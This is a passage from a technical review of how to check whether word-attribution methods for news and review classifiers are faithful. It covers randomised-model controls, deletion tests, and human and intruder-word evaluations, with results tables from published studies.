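| shares | 4 | 100 | 2% | 3.91 | 8 | 196 |
| profit | 2 | 80 | 1% | 4.61 | 5 | 184 |
| bank | 3 | 60 | 5% | 3.00 | 4 | 90 |

If a stop-word filter then removes "said", the top three words are "team", "season" and "coach" for Sports and "shares", "profit" and "bank" for Business. A reader would give both lists the highest score, and the lists share no tokens.

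Over many articles the random scores average one half, so a word's final score is half the number of articles containing it times the rarity weight. This is close to tf-idf. Summing the scores over the Sports articles puts "team" far above "shares". The rarity weight moves "new" down to fourth place; without it, "new" would lead both lists once "said" is removed. In a real run the scores would vary somewhat around these averages, but "coach" would still score higher than "new" about 99 times in 100.

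Random scores between −1 and 1 would mostly cancel out, but in the Sports articles the remainder is typically about three times as large for "team", "season" and "coach" as for "new" or "shares". So any of those three words with a positive remainder will tend to lead the Sports list.

Sobhy used a similar rule for the French news lists, but without the rarity weight. Random scores would therefore also have ranked "football" high for Sport and low for Politique, whatever CamemBERT had learned. They would have ranked "de" and "la" even higher, so the real scores, or a filter, probably affected the rankings. Running the same 199 articles through a randomised copy of the classifier would show how much of the rest of the rankings depends on training.

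### Convincing features from random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT with random weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the network's internal activity correlated with the sentiment, and a simple classifier trained on the activity could predict the sentiment to some extent. The paper notes that correcting for the large number of correlations would remove most of the first result. The second result is not very surprising, since a random network still gives different words different patterns of activity, and the classifier can learn which patterns go with praise.

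A study of sparse autoencoders comes closer to word lists. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens that activate it most strongly, much as one reads a top-word list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used only that description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature.

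In the largest model, the descriptions did about as well for random weights as for trained ones. This held even when the token vectors were random too, so pretrained vectors are not necessary. But when each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, the descriptions did little better than guessing. It seems to be enough that a token always has the same vector, because a random network can then have a feature that responds to "coach" wherever it occurs.

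Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were mostly tied to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. For smaller Pythia models, the scores also favoured the trained version, as an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found for models with a single layer. But a list of top words can't show the difference that Heap and colleagues found in the large models, because a feature that responds to the word "coach" and one that responds to the idea of coaching could both have "coach" at the top.

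One can also randomise the explaining program instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when classifiers predicted a property of the text from five features.

### Is the control fair to the methods?

A method can fail the control because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network's highlights will fall on it, and a trained network's will correctly do the same. They therefore made pictures in which an object that decided the label, such as an espresso, stood next to one that didn't, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the control in 2018, passed it on these pictures because it highlighted only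 the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

News items are rather like the digits, because a sports report consists largely of sports words. A faithful method could easily produce similar lists of top Sports words for a trained and a random network. The hybrid newsgroup messages of Poerner and colleagues are closer to the espresso and the baboon, and would make the control fairer. Yona and Greenfeld agree with the control's premise that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that a well-designed version may be too easy to pass.

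The similarity measure can also be misleading. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on the usual measure for images, because one sample of noise doesn't resemble another. The measure therefore makes noisy methods look better than they are. In the tests of Zafar and colleagues, a method that returned fresh noise would have an overlap of only 14% with the untrained classifier, a lower and therefore better result than KernelSHAP's. But it would also have an overlap of 14% between two trained classifiers, while a word counter would score 100% on both. Reporting the two figures together makes it possible to detect both kinds of faulty method.

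Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, no change in the upper layers can make that part affect the output, so a faithful explanation must stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did poorly on the weight test, but beat several gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and checked how the prediction changed. The objection applies directly to the test by Zafar and colleagues, who kept the whole encoder. However, it probably doesn't account for gradient length's poor result. KernelSHAP scores words by how the output changes when they are missing, and its overlap fell from 65% to 29%, which suggests that the untrained classifiers responded to different words.

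Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. They averaged the scores over 50 slightly altered copies of each image to reduce the noise, and this narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also proposed a version without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and computes

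$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, $e$ the original explanation and $\hat e$ the one after randomisation. A faithful explanation should become more disordered, so $q$ should be positive. No method came out ahead on all the image datasets and networks they tried.

These objections matter a good deal for ranking attribution methods, but less for the top-word check. If a random network yields an equally topical list, the list is no evidence of what the trained classifier learned, even if the attribution method is entirely faithful and the task explains the similarity. Zafar and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. On most of their untrained classifiers, deleting the top-scoring words changed the prediction sooner than deleting random words did, so the scores described those networks to some degree.

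### The control on AG News

For AG News, it would be best to randomise the classifier twice, once in the head only and once throughout. If topical words remain among the top words only when the pretrained encoder is kept, they come from pretraining. If they remain there in both cases, the documents and the pooling rule are enough to produce them. A third network, trained on shuffled labels, would show whether any kind of training raises the rank of these words.

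The word lists for a class must come from the same documents for every model. If the researcher groups articles by each model's predicted class, a random network may put sports and business reports together under Sports, and its Sports list will look bad because the articles are mixed. The attribution method would then seem to pass the control even if it ignored the network. Using the trained classifier's groups for every model avoids this.

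The check also needs more than one random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a simple test whose smallest possible p-value with $B$ random networks is $1/(B+1)$. If the trained classifier's list has higher precision than the list from each of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper calls this kind of correction "a low bar". A misleading method that favours the words most typical of the network's label could pass the hybrid newsgroup test, and it passes this one easily too. It returns "coach" for Sports with a trained classifier but a jumble with a random one, because the random classifier gives Sports reports all sorts of labels.

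## Deleting the top words and watching the prediction

Comparing a classifier with a random network can show that a topical list would have appeared without any training, but not whether the trained classifier needs the words on the list. A deletion test checks this by removing words from a text in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and measuring how the prediction changes. A reveal test starts from a fully masked text and restores the highest-scoring words first. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should collapse early in the deletion test and recover early in the reveal test.

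Nobody judges the words in either test, so "caltech" can score as well as "coach". When Arras and colleagues deleted words from newsgroup messages, they found a difference between two methods whose word lists had looked equally good.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that many later papers use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of highest-scoring words:

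$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "Coach praises team after cup final" a 96% probability of Sports, and the attribution method picks out "coach" and "cup". If "praises team after final" gets 70% and "coach cup" gets 90%, comprehensiveness is 0.26 and sufficiency is 0.06. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that losing the words hurts the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the words do almost as well alone as the whole text does. (The name is confusing, since a lower value means that the words are more nearly sufficient.)

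DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report the values for random word scores, because the results depend a good deal on the classifier. On film reviews, they compared these values with how well each method's scores agreed with the passages that people had marked as evidence, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
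| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three real methods, attention ranks first and LIME last for agreement with people, but ranking them by comprehensiveness reverses the order. Choosing a method by plausibility would therefore have selected the one whose words affected the classifier's prediction least. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that even the words people mark don't necessarily do well on these tests.

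### Word lists and deletion tests on AG News

Hou and Castanon ran both kinds of check on AG News, and the checks favoured different methods.

Their own method tries to solve a problem with networks such as RoBERTa, which pass a text through 12 layers. Each layer mixes information from all positions, so by the sixth layer the vector at the position of "coach" also carries something of "season" and "said". Earlier research had found that the first layers deal largely with word order and grammar and the last ones more with the task. Hou and Castanon therefore wanted to use only the later part of the network, but the vectors there no longer belong to single words. Their method maps the scores back to words in three steps:

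1. Stop at a chosen layer. Multiply each component of each vector by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and add up the products. This gives a score $g_j$ for each position $j$.
2. Pass each vector to the language-model head, the part of RoBERTa that learned to guess masked words during pretraining. It returns a probability $P_{ji}$ that the vector at position $j$ stands for token $i$.
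3. Share out the position scores among the article's tokens according to these probabilities, and set negative results to zero:

$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j P_{ji}\,g_j\Big)$$

Suppose the position of "coach" has a score of 2.0 and the position of "said" has 0.5, and the head gives "coach" a probability of 0.7 at the first position and 0.2 at the second. The score for "coach" is then $0.7 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The method can optionally count only the most probable tokens at each position.

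The head was trained to decode vectors from the last layer, and Hou and Castanon conjecture that it can also decode those from earlier layers because all layers share the same space. If the head recovers some tokens poorly, those tokens get too little credit, however much they contribute to the class.

The deletion test replaced tokens with a mask token, cut them off from the network's attention and tracked accuracy as the share of hidden tokens grew. The area under the accuracy curve is roughly the average accuracy over the test. It should be low when the top words are hidden first and high when they are revealed first.

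| Attribution method | Words hidden (lower is better) | Words revealed (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.567 | 0.905 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.661 | 0.897 |
| Occlusion | 0.731 | 0.894 |
| Hou and Castanon, layer 6 | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| LIME | 0.792 | 0.851 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| Random order | 0.841 | 0.829 |

Layer 6 was the best of the 12 layers, so using its results makes their method look slightly better than it is. LIME was at a disadvantage because it tested only 25 altered copies of each item. An item often has 40 or more tokens, and 25 results aren't enough to determine 40 separate scores.

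For the lists, they pooled the scores by predicted class, weighted them by rarity in Wikipedia and kept the top 50 tokens. These are the numbers of tokens that each pair of lists shares, counting a stray backslash as a token:

| Attribution method | World, Sports | World, Business | Sports, Business | Sports, Sci/Tech | Business, Sci/Tech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled Shapley values | 20 | 16 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
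| Integrated gradients | 25 | 21 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 24 | 25 | 30 | 14 | 17 |
| Hou and Castanon, layer 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Over these five pairs, token overlap is about 4% for their method, 25% for sampled Shapley values, 32% for integrated gradients and 44% for occlusion. The World and Sci/Tech lists share one token ("ASHINGTON") with their method, nine with integrated gradients and ten with occlusion.

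Hou and Castanon's method looks best judging by the lists, but sampled Shapley values do best on the deletion test. Hou and Castanon regard the shared tokens as noise, important to the structure of the text but unhelpful for telling the classes apart.

### Are the shared tokens mistakes?

Nine of the tokens in the Shapley lists appear under World, Sports and Business but not under Sci/Tech: "NEW", "YORK", "ONDON", "ASHINGTON", "ANGEL", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday" and "yesterday". Most of these look like pieces of the place names that open news agency reports, and the rest refer to days. As with "Reuters", the classifier may really use these tokens as evidence against Sci/Tech, in which case they belong in the lists for the other three classes.

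With two classes this defence is much weaker, because a word that counts for one class must count against the other. On film reviews, integrated gradients had "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" among its top words for both positive and negative sentences, which does look like a fault. Its deletion score there was consistent with the lists: it was also poor, at 0.756, compared with 0.770 for a random order and 0.609 for Hou and Castanon's best layer.

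Hou and Castanon suggest another explanation for the good deletion scores on AG News. Hiding punctuation, place names and weekdays may produce text so unlike the training data that the classifier fails for that reason alone. The reveal test gives this some support, since the gap between their method and sampled Shapley values shrinks there from 0.172 to 0.010. But hiding the same number of tokens in random order does far less damage, so masking alone can't be the cause. For the explanation to hold, removing place names and commas would have to make a text less like the training data than removing some of its nouns does.

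Part of the gap may come from how Shapley values are calculated. The calculation adds tokens to an empty text and notes the change, which is almost the same operation as the test. Shapley values also keep their sign, so when most tokens have been hidden, those that remain count against the class and push the prediction towards another one. Hou and Castanon's scores don't have this effect, because every token that counts against the class gets a zero. Their method kept up with every method except sampled Shapley values until about 40% of the tokens were hidden.

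The methods were also applied to different classifiers. Hou and Castanon took the rival methods' scores from a public collection and trained their own RoBERTa to match the collection's classifier. For an item about a Dutch music shop, the collection's classifier gives Sci/Tech a probability of 0.997 and theirs gives 0.991. Their lists include "Reuters" for World and Business only, while the integrated gradients lists include it for World, Sports and Sci/Tech only. This difference may come from the attribution methods, or the two classifiers may have learned to use the word differently.

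Simple edits would help decide between these explanations. A sentence still reads like news after "on Tuesday" is cut or "(Reuters)" is replaced with "(AP)". If the prediction changes after such an edit, the classifier uses the token. If it changes only when a mask replaces the token, the deletion score is suspect.

### Gaps that the classifier never saw in training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an example that isolates the problem. Suppose we train BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The result depends on what the model predicts for the mask. Because the mask never appeared in that training, this prediction comes largely from the initial weights and other settings.

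Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word changed the prediction, whatever the reason. But they argue that people who are told a word is important expect to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence, and the random seed is not part of that explanation.

They compared five ways of removing words by deleting random words from two datasets and measuring how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. Using a mask token and blocking attention to the word were the two least harmful methods. Replacing the word's vector with zeros was up to 10 percentage points worse than using a mask token. Filling the gap with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it gives the most natural text. But a likely word can add misleading evidence, so accuracy loss may not be a good measure of unnaturalness here. Hou and Castanon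 used the two least harmful methods together, though both still reduce accuracy.

To address this, Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the method of removing words, such as replacing them with mask tokens or zeros, made almost no difference.

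This training also changed which attribution methods looked good. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, these were the sufficiency scores in percentage points, where lower is better:

| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Best of many random word sets | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchor scores better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the other model. The last row is the most worrying, because a search through up to about a thousand random sets of words can find a few words that make the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text does. Hase and colleagues think this is easier on unfamiliar inputs because deleting some combinations of words pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A method that searches for a high deletion score may therefore find quirks in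 how the model handles text with missing words.

Training on gaps has a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier, because it produces a different classifier. Hase and colleagues criticize other remedies for similar reasons. Retraining after removing the top words from all the texts tests many explanations together but not individual ones, and a second model trained only to judge explanations may not behave like the first.

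A more recent proposal removes words by chance. Each word stays with a probability equal to its attribution score, so there is no need for a fixed cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. They therefore raise all $m$ scores of a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

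$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If one method's scores are the squares of another's, the uncorrected measure can rate the two methods differently, while the corrected one rates them equally. On two language models, Llama and Mistral, no method was consistently best at keeping the words that suffice for the output. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but each altered copy still has zeros in place of whole words, and zeros did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that results depend on how words are removed, and that comparisons need to remove them in the same way.

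### Ten measures on AG News

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, applied ten measures of faithfulness to an LSTM and a transformer trained on AG News. These are three of the results for the LSTM:

| Attribution method | Deletion (lower is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | Mean rank over ten measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.122 | −0.001 | 2.9 |
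| Gradient SHAP | 0.161 | 0.019 | 2.9 |
| DeepFaith | 0.197 | 0.629 | 2.9 |
| LIME | 0.284 | 0.269 | 4.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.375 | 0.052 | 4.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.496 | 0.952 | 6.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.568 | 0.077 | 7.9 |

The deletion score here is the average probability the classifier gives the predicted class as the top words are removed. Monotonicity correlation measures whether perturbing higher-scoring words makes the prediction vary more. Occlusion has the best deletion score but the worst monotonicity correlation. KernelSHAP has the best monotonicity correlation but the second-worst deletion score.

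KernelSHAP's score of 0.952 probably reflects a quirk of the measure rather than nearly perfect attributions, because Guo and colleagues let the method test only ten altered copies of each text. Something may also have gone wrong with integrated gradients, which got exactly the same values as the plain gradient on at least eight of the ten measures for both networks.

DeepFaith is the paper's own method, a network that learns to predict attribution scores. It first imitates explanations from existing methods, leaving out any that fell in roughly the worst fifth on any of the ten measures. It then learns to make the total score of a set of words match the effect of removing them. DeepFaith tied for the best mean rank on both networks, but this is less impressive because it was trained towards the same measures. A second table in the paper also gives its deletion score on the LSTM as 0.297,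 which would change its mean rank there from 2.9 to 3.0 and break the tie.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one set of scores can be the best on all ten measures at once. But their proof assumes that words can be scored so that removing a set with a higher total always has at least as large an effect as removing a set with a lower total. Redundant clues can make this impossible. Suppose "Olympic" and "Games" can each stand in for the other, so that removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the Sports probability by 0.6. Removing "won" always lowers it by 0.3. "Won" must then score higher than "Games", because removing "won" alone lowers the probability more than removing "Games" alone. But removing "Olympic" and "Games" lowers it more than removing "Olympic" and "won", so "Games" must also score higher than "won", which is a contradiction.

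### When comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four inputs for which three standard criteria each prefer a different explanation. Treat the inputs as the words of a four-word text that the classifier assigns to its class with a probability of 1:

| Top two words | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
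| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and second | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second and third | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency ranks the second and third words above the third and fourth, while comprehensiveness reverses that order. Both rank the first and second words last, even though removing the first word alone lowers the probability by 0.60, four times as much as removing any other single word. A third criterion, infidelity, compares each word's score with the actual effect of removing that word, so it favors the first and second words. The criteria conflict even though adding a word to the text never lowers the probability in this model.

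Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria measure different things. Highlighting a set of words may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. They argue that the choice of criterion should depend on the explanation's purpose, and they apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants.

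The same reasoning applies to a list of top words. An editor who wants to know whether a classifier will still work on a newspaper without agency names should care about comprehensiveness, because those words will be missing. Someone who worries that a stray "quickinfo" could make the classifier label any article as Business should care about sufficiency. A method may be good enough for only one of these purposes.

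### Deleting the list itself

The deletion test of Hou and Castanon, like that of Arras and colleagues, supports the scores within single texts but not the pooled list. Testing the list requires deleting its tokens from every article in the class, as Mor and colleagues did with reviews and tweets.

The fall in the prediction then has to be compared with the fall after deleting other words. These can be an equal number of words that are about as common in those articles, or a list made by counting words. Suppose deleting the 50 World tokens lowers the average probability of World by 0.30, deleting equally common words lowers it by 0.05, and deleting the top 50 words by count lowers it by 0.29. The classifier clearly depends on the listed words, which nobody could have learned just from reading the list, but the attribution method has found hardly anything that counting would have missed.

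A small fall is harder to interpret. News items contain so many clues that hiding tokens at random still left an average accuracy of 84% in Hou and Castanon's test. Deleting "coach" may not change the prediction if "season" and "cup" are still there, even if the classifier uses "coach" whenever it occurs. The deletion may also be too small to matter, as when Sobhy masked four tokens in 199 French articles. Inserting "coach" into articles from other classes would be a better test of whether the classifier responds to it.

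A large fall in the prediction doesn't show whether the deleted word is topical or a shortcut. If the classifier relies on "Reuters", deleting it will lower the prediction just as deleting "minister" does. Someone has to read the list of top words to notice that "Reuters" is a poor reason for calling an article World news.

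## People, reference lists and language models as judges of the words

Researchers usually judge their own top-word lists, and they already know which topic the words should fit. Some have instead used strangers, experts, simpler classifiers or language models as judges. These judges may be less biased, but most still measure something other than faithfulness.

### Guessing the class of a news item

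Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed people the top words of AG News items and asked them to name the class. They trained BERT on the dataset, took 25 correctly classified items from each class and ranked each item's words using seven attribution methods and at random. People saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original places, with a dot for each hidden word. Five workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site judged each version and could answer "I don't know". An item counted as recognised if the right class got more votes than any other answer.

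| Attribution method | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 79% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 82.0 |
| Attention, all layers | 73% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 76.9 |
| Gradient | 65% | 72% | 69% | 77% | 72.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 56% | 72% | 77% | 81% | 72.8 |
| Gradient times input | 61% | 68% | 76% | 74% | 71.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 61% | 61% | 69% | 77% | 68.1 |
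| Random words | 46% | 57% | 70% | 73% | 64.1 |
| LIME | 33% | 61% | 69% | 75% | 62.9 |

The overall score includes the results for 30 words and gives more weight to the harder versions. With 100 items, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The row for random words shows that people can name the topic from words the network may never have used. They recognised 46% of the items from five random words and 70% from twenty, against 25% for guessing. An unfaithful list with "profit" and "shares" would therefore do better on this test than a faithful one with "quickinfo" and "Reuters".

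A typical item has about 40 words, so the 40-word version showed most or all of the text. People were still right at most 81% of the time, less often than when they saw only the top 20 words from integrated gradients. Lu and colleagues found that showing more words often turned a right answer into a wrong one, for 15 of the 100 items with integrated gradients and 29 with the plain gradient. Hiding confusing words helps people guess, but a faithful explanation may have to include them.

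Lu and colleagues also tested 100 items that BERT had misclassified. When people saw the top five words from integrated gradients, they chose the true class in 50 cases, compared with 15 for random words and at most 29 for any other method. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that attribution methods are useful for such items. But if the scores were meant to explain the class BERT chose, a good list should have led people to choose the same wrong class.

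### Do people agree with deletion tests?

Lu and colleagues compared their human scores with published automatic measures on film reviews. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but people did worse with its words than with random ones. Across six methods and the random baseline, the rank correlation between the human scores and comprehensiveness is only about 0.13. Without LIME it is about 0.81, so LIME accounts for nearly all the disagreement. A measure based on deleting words and retraining the classifier ranked methods in the same order as the human scores, but it covered only three methods, and their order would match by chance one time in six.

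The two columns of that comparison come from different runs of LIME. The deletion scores came from another group's explanations, while Lu and colleagues ran LIME with the default settings of the Captum software library, probably using about 50 altered copies of each text.

LIME's results depend heavily on the number of copies it uses. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, measured the share of words that must be deleted, in order of their scores, before a classifier changes its answer. For a neural network that separated atheism from Christianity messages, the share was 53% with 500 copies and 26% with 5,000. For a linear classifier, where the exact order is known, the best possible share was 16%, and LIME needed 44% with 500 copies and 19% with 5,000.

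Nguyen's human test was also better suited to measuring faithfulness. People saw the whole message with 10 or 20 words highlighted and had to guess the network's answer, whether or not it was right. The instructions warned them that the network made mistakes, and Nguyen deliberately included many messages it had misclassified. The reported totals imply 144 newsgroup messages, about 44 of them misclassified. Someone who ignored the highlights and always gave the true class would have been right only 69% of the time, and to do better, people needed highlights that pointed to the network's errors.

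Under these conditions, Nguyen found a moderate correlation between human results and deletion measures, and other factors also affected people's answers. This is more believable than the disagreement over LIME, though with a moderate correlation a method could still easily do well on one and badly on the other.

### One explanation, three purposes

Whether people find an explanation helpful depends on what they have to do with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks, each for a different purpose:

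- **Revealing the model's behaviour.** People saw a text with each of two networks' top words or phrases highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network. One was much more accurate than the other, but both gave this text the same label.
- **Justifying a prediction.** People saw only three words or phrases and guessed the class that the network had predicted with high confidence.
- **Investigating an uncertain prediction.** People saw evidence for and against the predicted class, along with the network's probabilities, and guessed the true class.

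A confident right answer earned 1 point and an unsure one 0.5, with the same amounts deducted for wrong answers. Half of the texts in each task were ones that the networks had misclassified. These are some of the average scores for abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics:

| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Guessing the predicted class | Investigating uncertain predictions |
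| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Random words | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

LIME was the worst method in Lu and colleagues' study, but in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's it was easily the best at helping people guess the predicted class. It used 5,000 copies of each text in the second study, which may explain much of the difference, although the networks and datasets also differed. For uncertain predictions, LIME came sixth of nine methods. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that it found convincing words both for and against the predicted class, which left people undecided.

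The second task is closest to the top-word check, but it has one advantage over the AG News version. A list earned points for a misclassified abstract only if it led people to the network's wrong answer. LIME scored 0.64 on these abstracts, not far below its 0.75 on the others. A program that picked words typical of the abstract's real topic would have done badly on them. But a program that knew the network's answer and picked words typical of that answer could still have done well, as it could have on the hybrid newsgroup messages.

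The first task is closer to what a developer needs, and no method did well on it. For Amazon reviews, none was significantly better than random highlighting, and people barely agreed with one another. Ribeiro and colleagues' volunteers did much better with LIME, but they compared explanations of six messages at once, and one of the classifiers relied on header words, an obvious fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's weaker networks had fewer such faults. People also tended to prefer whichever explanation had more highlighted pieces, and some rated a phrase lower because it ran across the end of a sentence.

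### Sorting pooled words without their texts

In these tests people judged the words of one text at a time. *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2018) came closer to the top-word check by having people sort words pooled across texts. Its random forest assigned 178 Swedish news articles to Politics or Social Issues with 74% accuracy. The researchers scored each word by leaving it out and recording the change in probability, then averaged the scores and kept 14 words per class. Twenty-four members of a Facebook group for people who consider themselves gifted saw the 28 words in random order and chose a class for each.

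The majority agreed with the classifier on 22 words, 10 for Politics and 12 for Social Issues. Coin flips would produce at least 22 matches only about once in 540 tries. Nearly everyone put "the election" and "the party" under Politics. Only 16% put "light" there and 20% put "to be used" there, though both were on the classifier's Politics list.

The slightly better result for Social Issues is misleading. About 80% of people put "around" under Social Issues, the same share that put "the municipality board" under Politics, even though "around" has no topic. People had to choose one of the two classes, and they more easily put a word that clearly isn't political in the vaguer one. A "neither" option would have avoided this.

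The odd words may still be faithful to the classifier. A classifier trained on so few articles can easily pick up on "light" by accident, and Löfström and colleagues suggest that the small collection explains the insignificant words. Their survey couldn't separate quirks of the classifier from errors in the attribution scores.

They also showed six experts, including three senior researchers who had worked with the data, articles with predictions and highlighted words. For two articles that the classifier had confidently misclassified, the experts accepted the wrong prediction outright in 7 of 12 judgements. One expert justified this by the importance of a single listed word. The researchers who ran the study saw a risk that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and some of the articles could reasonably have gone in either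 class, so it's hard to say how much the words contributed.

### Readers add their own opinion

People make small, predictable errors even when they only have to read off a score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of short reviews in shades of red and asked people how important a given word was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so no real model's reasoning could influence the answers. Fifty people each rated one word in each of 150 sentences.

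Colour affected the ratings most, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably occurred because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Word length also affected ratings in a second study, in German, and in a third that used scores from integrated gradients. The word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars of equal width, the effect of length disappeared.

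The words' meaning also affected the ratings, which is more worrying for the top-word check. In the first study, people gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, whatever their colour. The model was supposedly judging sentiment, so people apparently mixed what they would have relied on themselves with what the colours showed. One person gave a full stop a 3 because it was hard to see why it would matter, although it was red.

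Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to people. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment on sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured word outside that phrase could make it seem less important. They confirmed the effect of word length but found no significant effect of position with random scores.

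The effects of word length and neighbouring words may be weaker in a printed list because it has no coloured boxes. People's own opinions probably have more influence, because in a top-word check they judge whether the words fit the topic. For example, someone who expects a Sports list to contain "coach" can easily find a reason why "night" belongs there too.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

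One remedy is not to tell people the topic. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised such a test for topic models, programs that find groups of related words in unlabelled texts. They took the five most probable words of a group and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this group but probable in another. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" is easy to spot. If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and about one in six will be right.

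The score for a group, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

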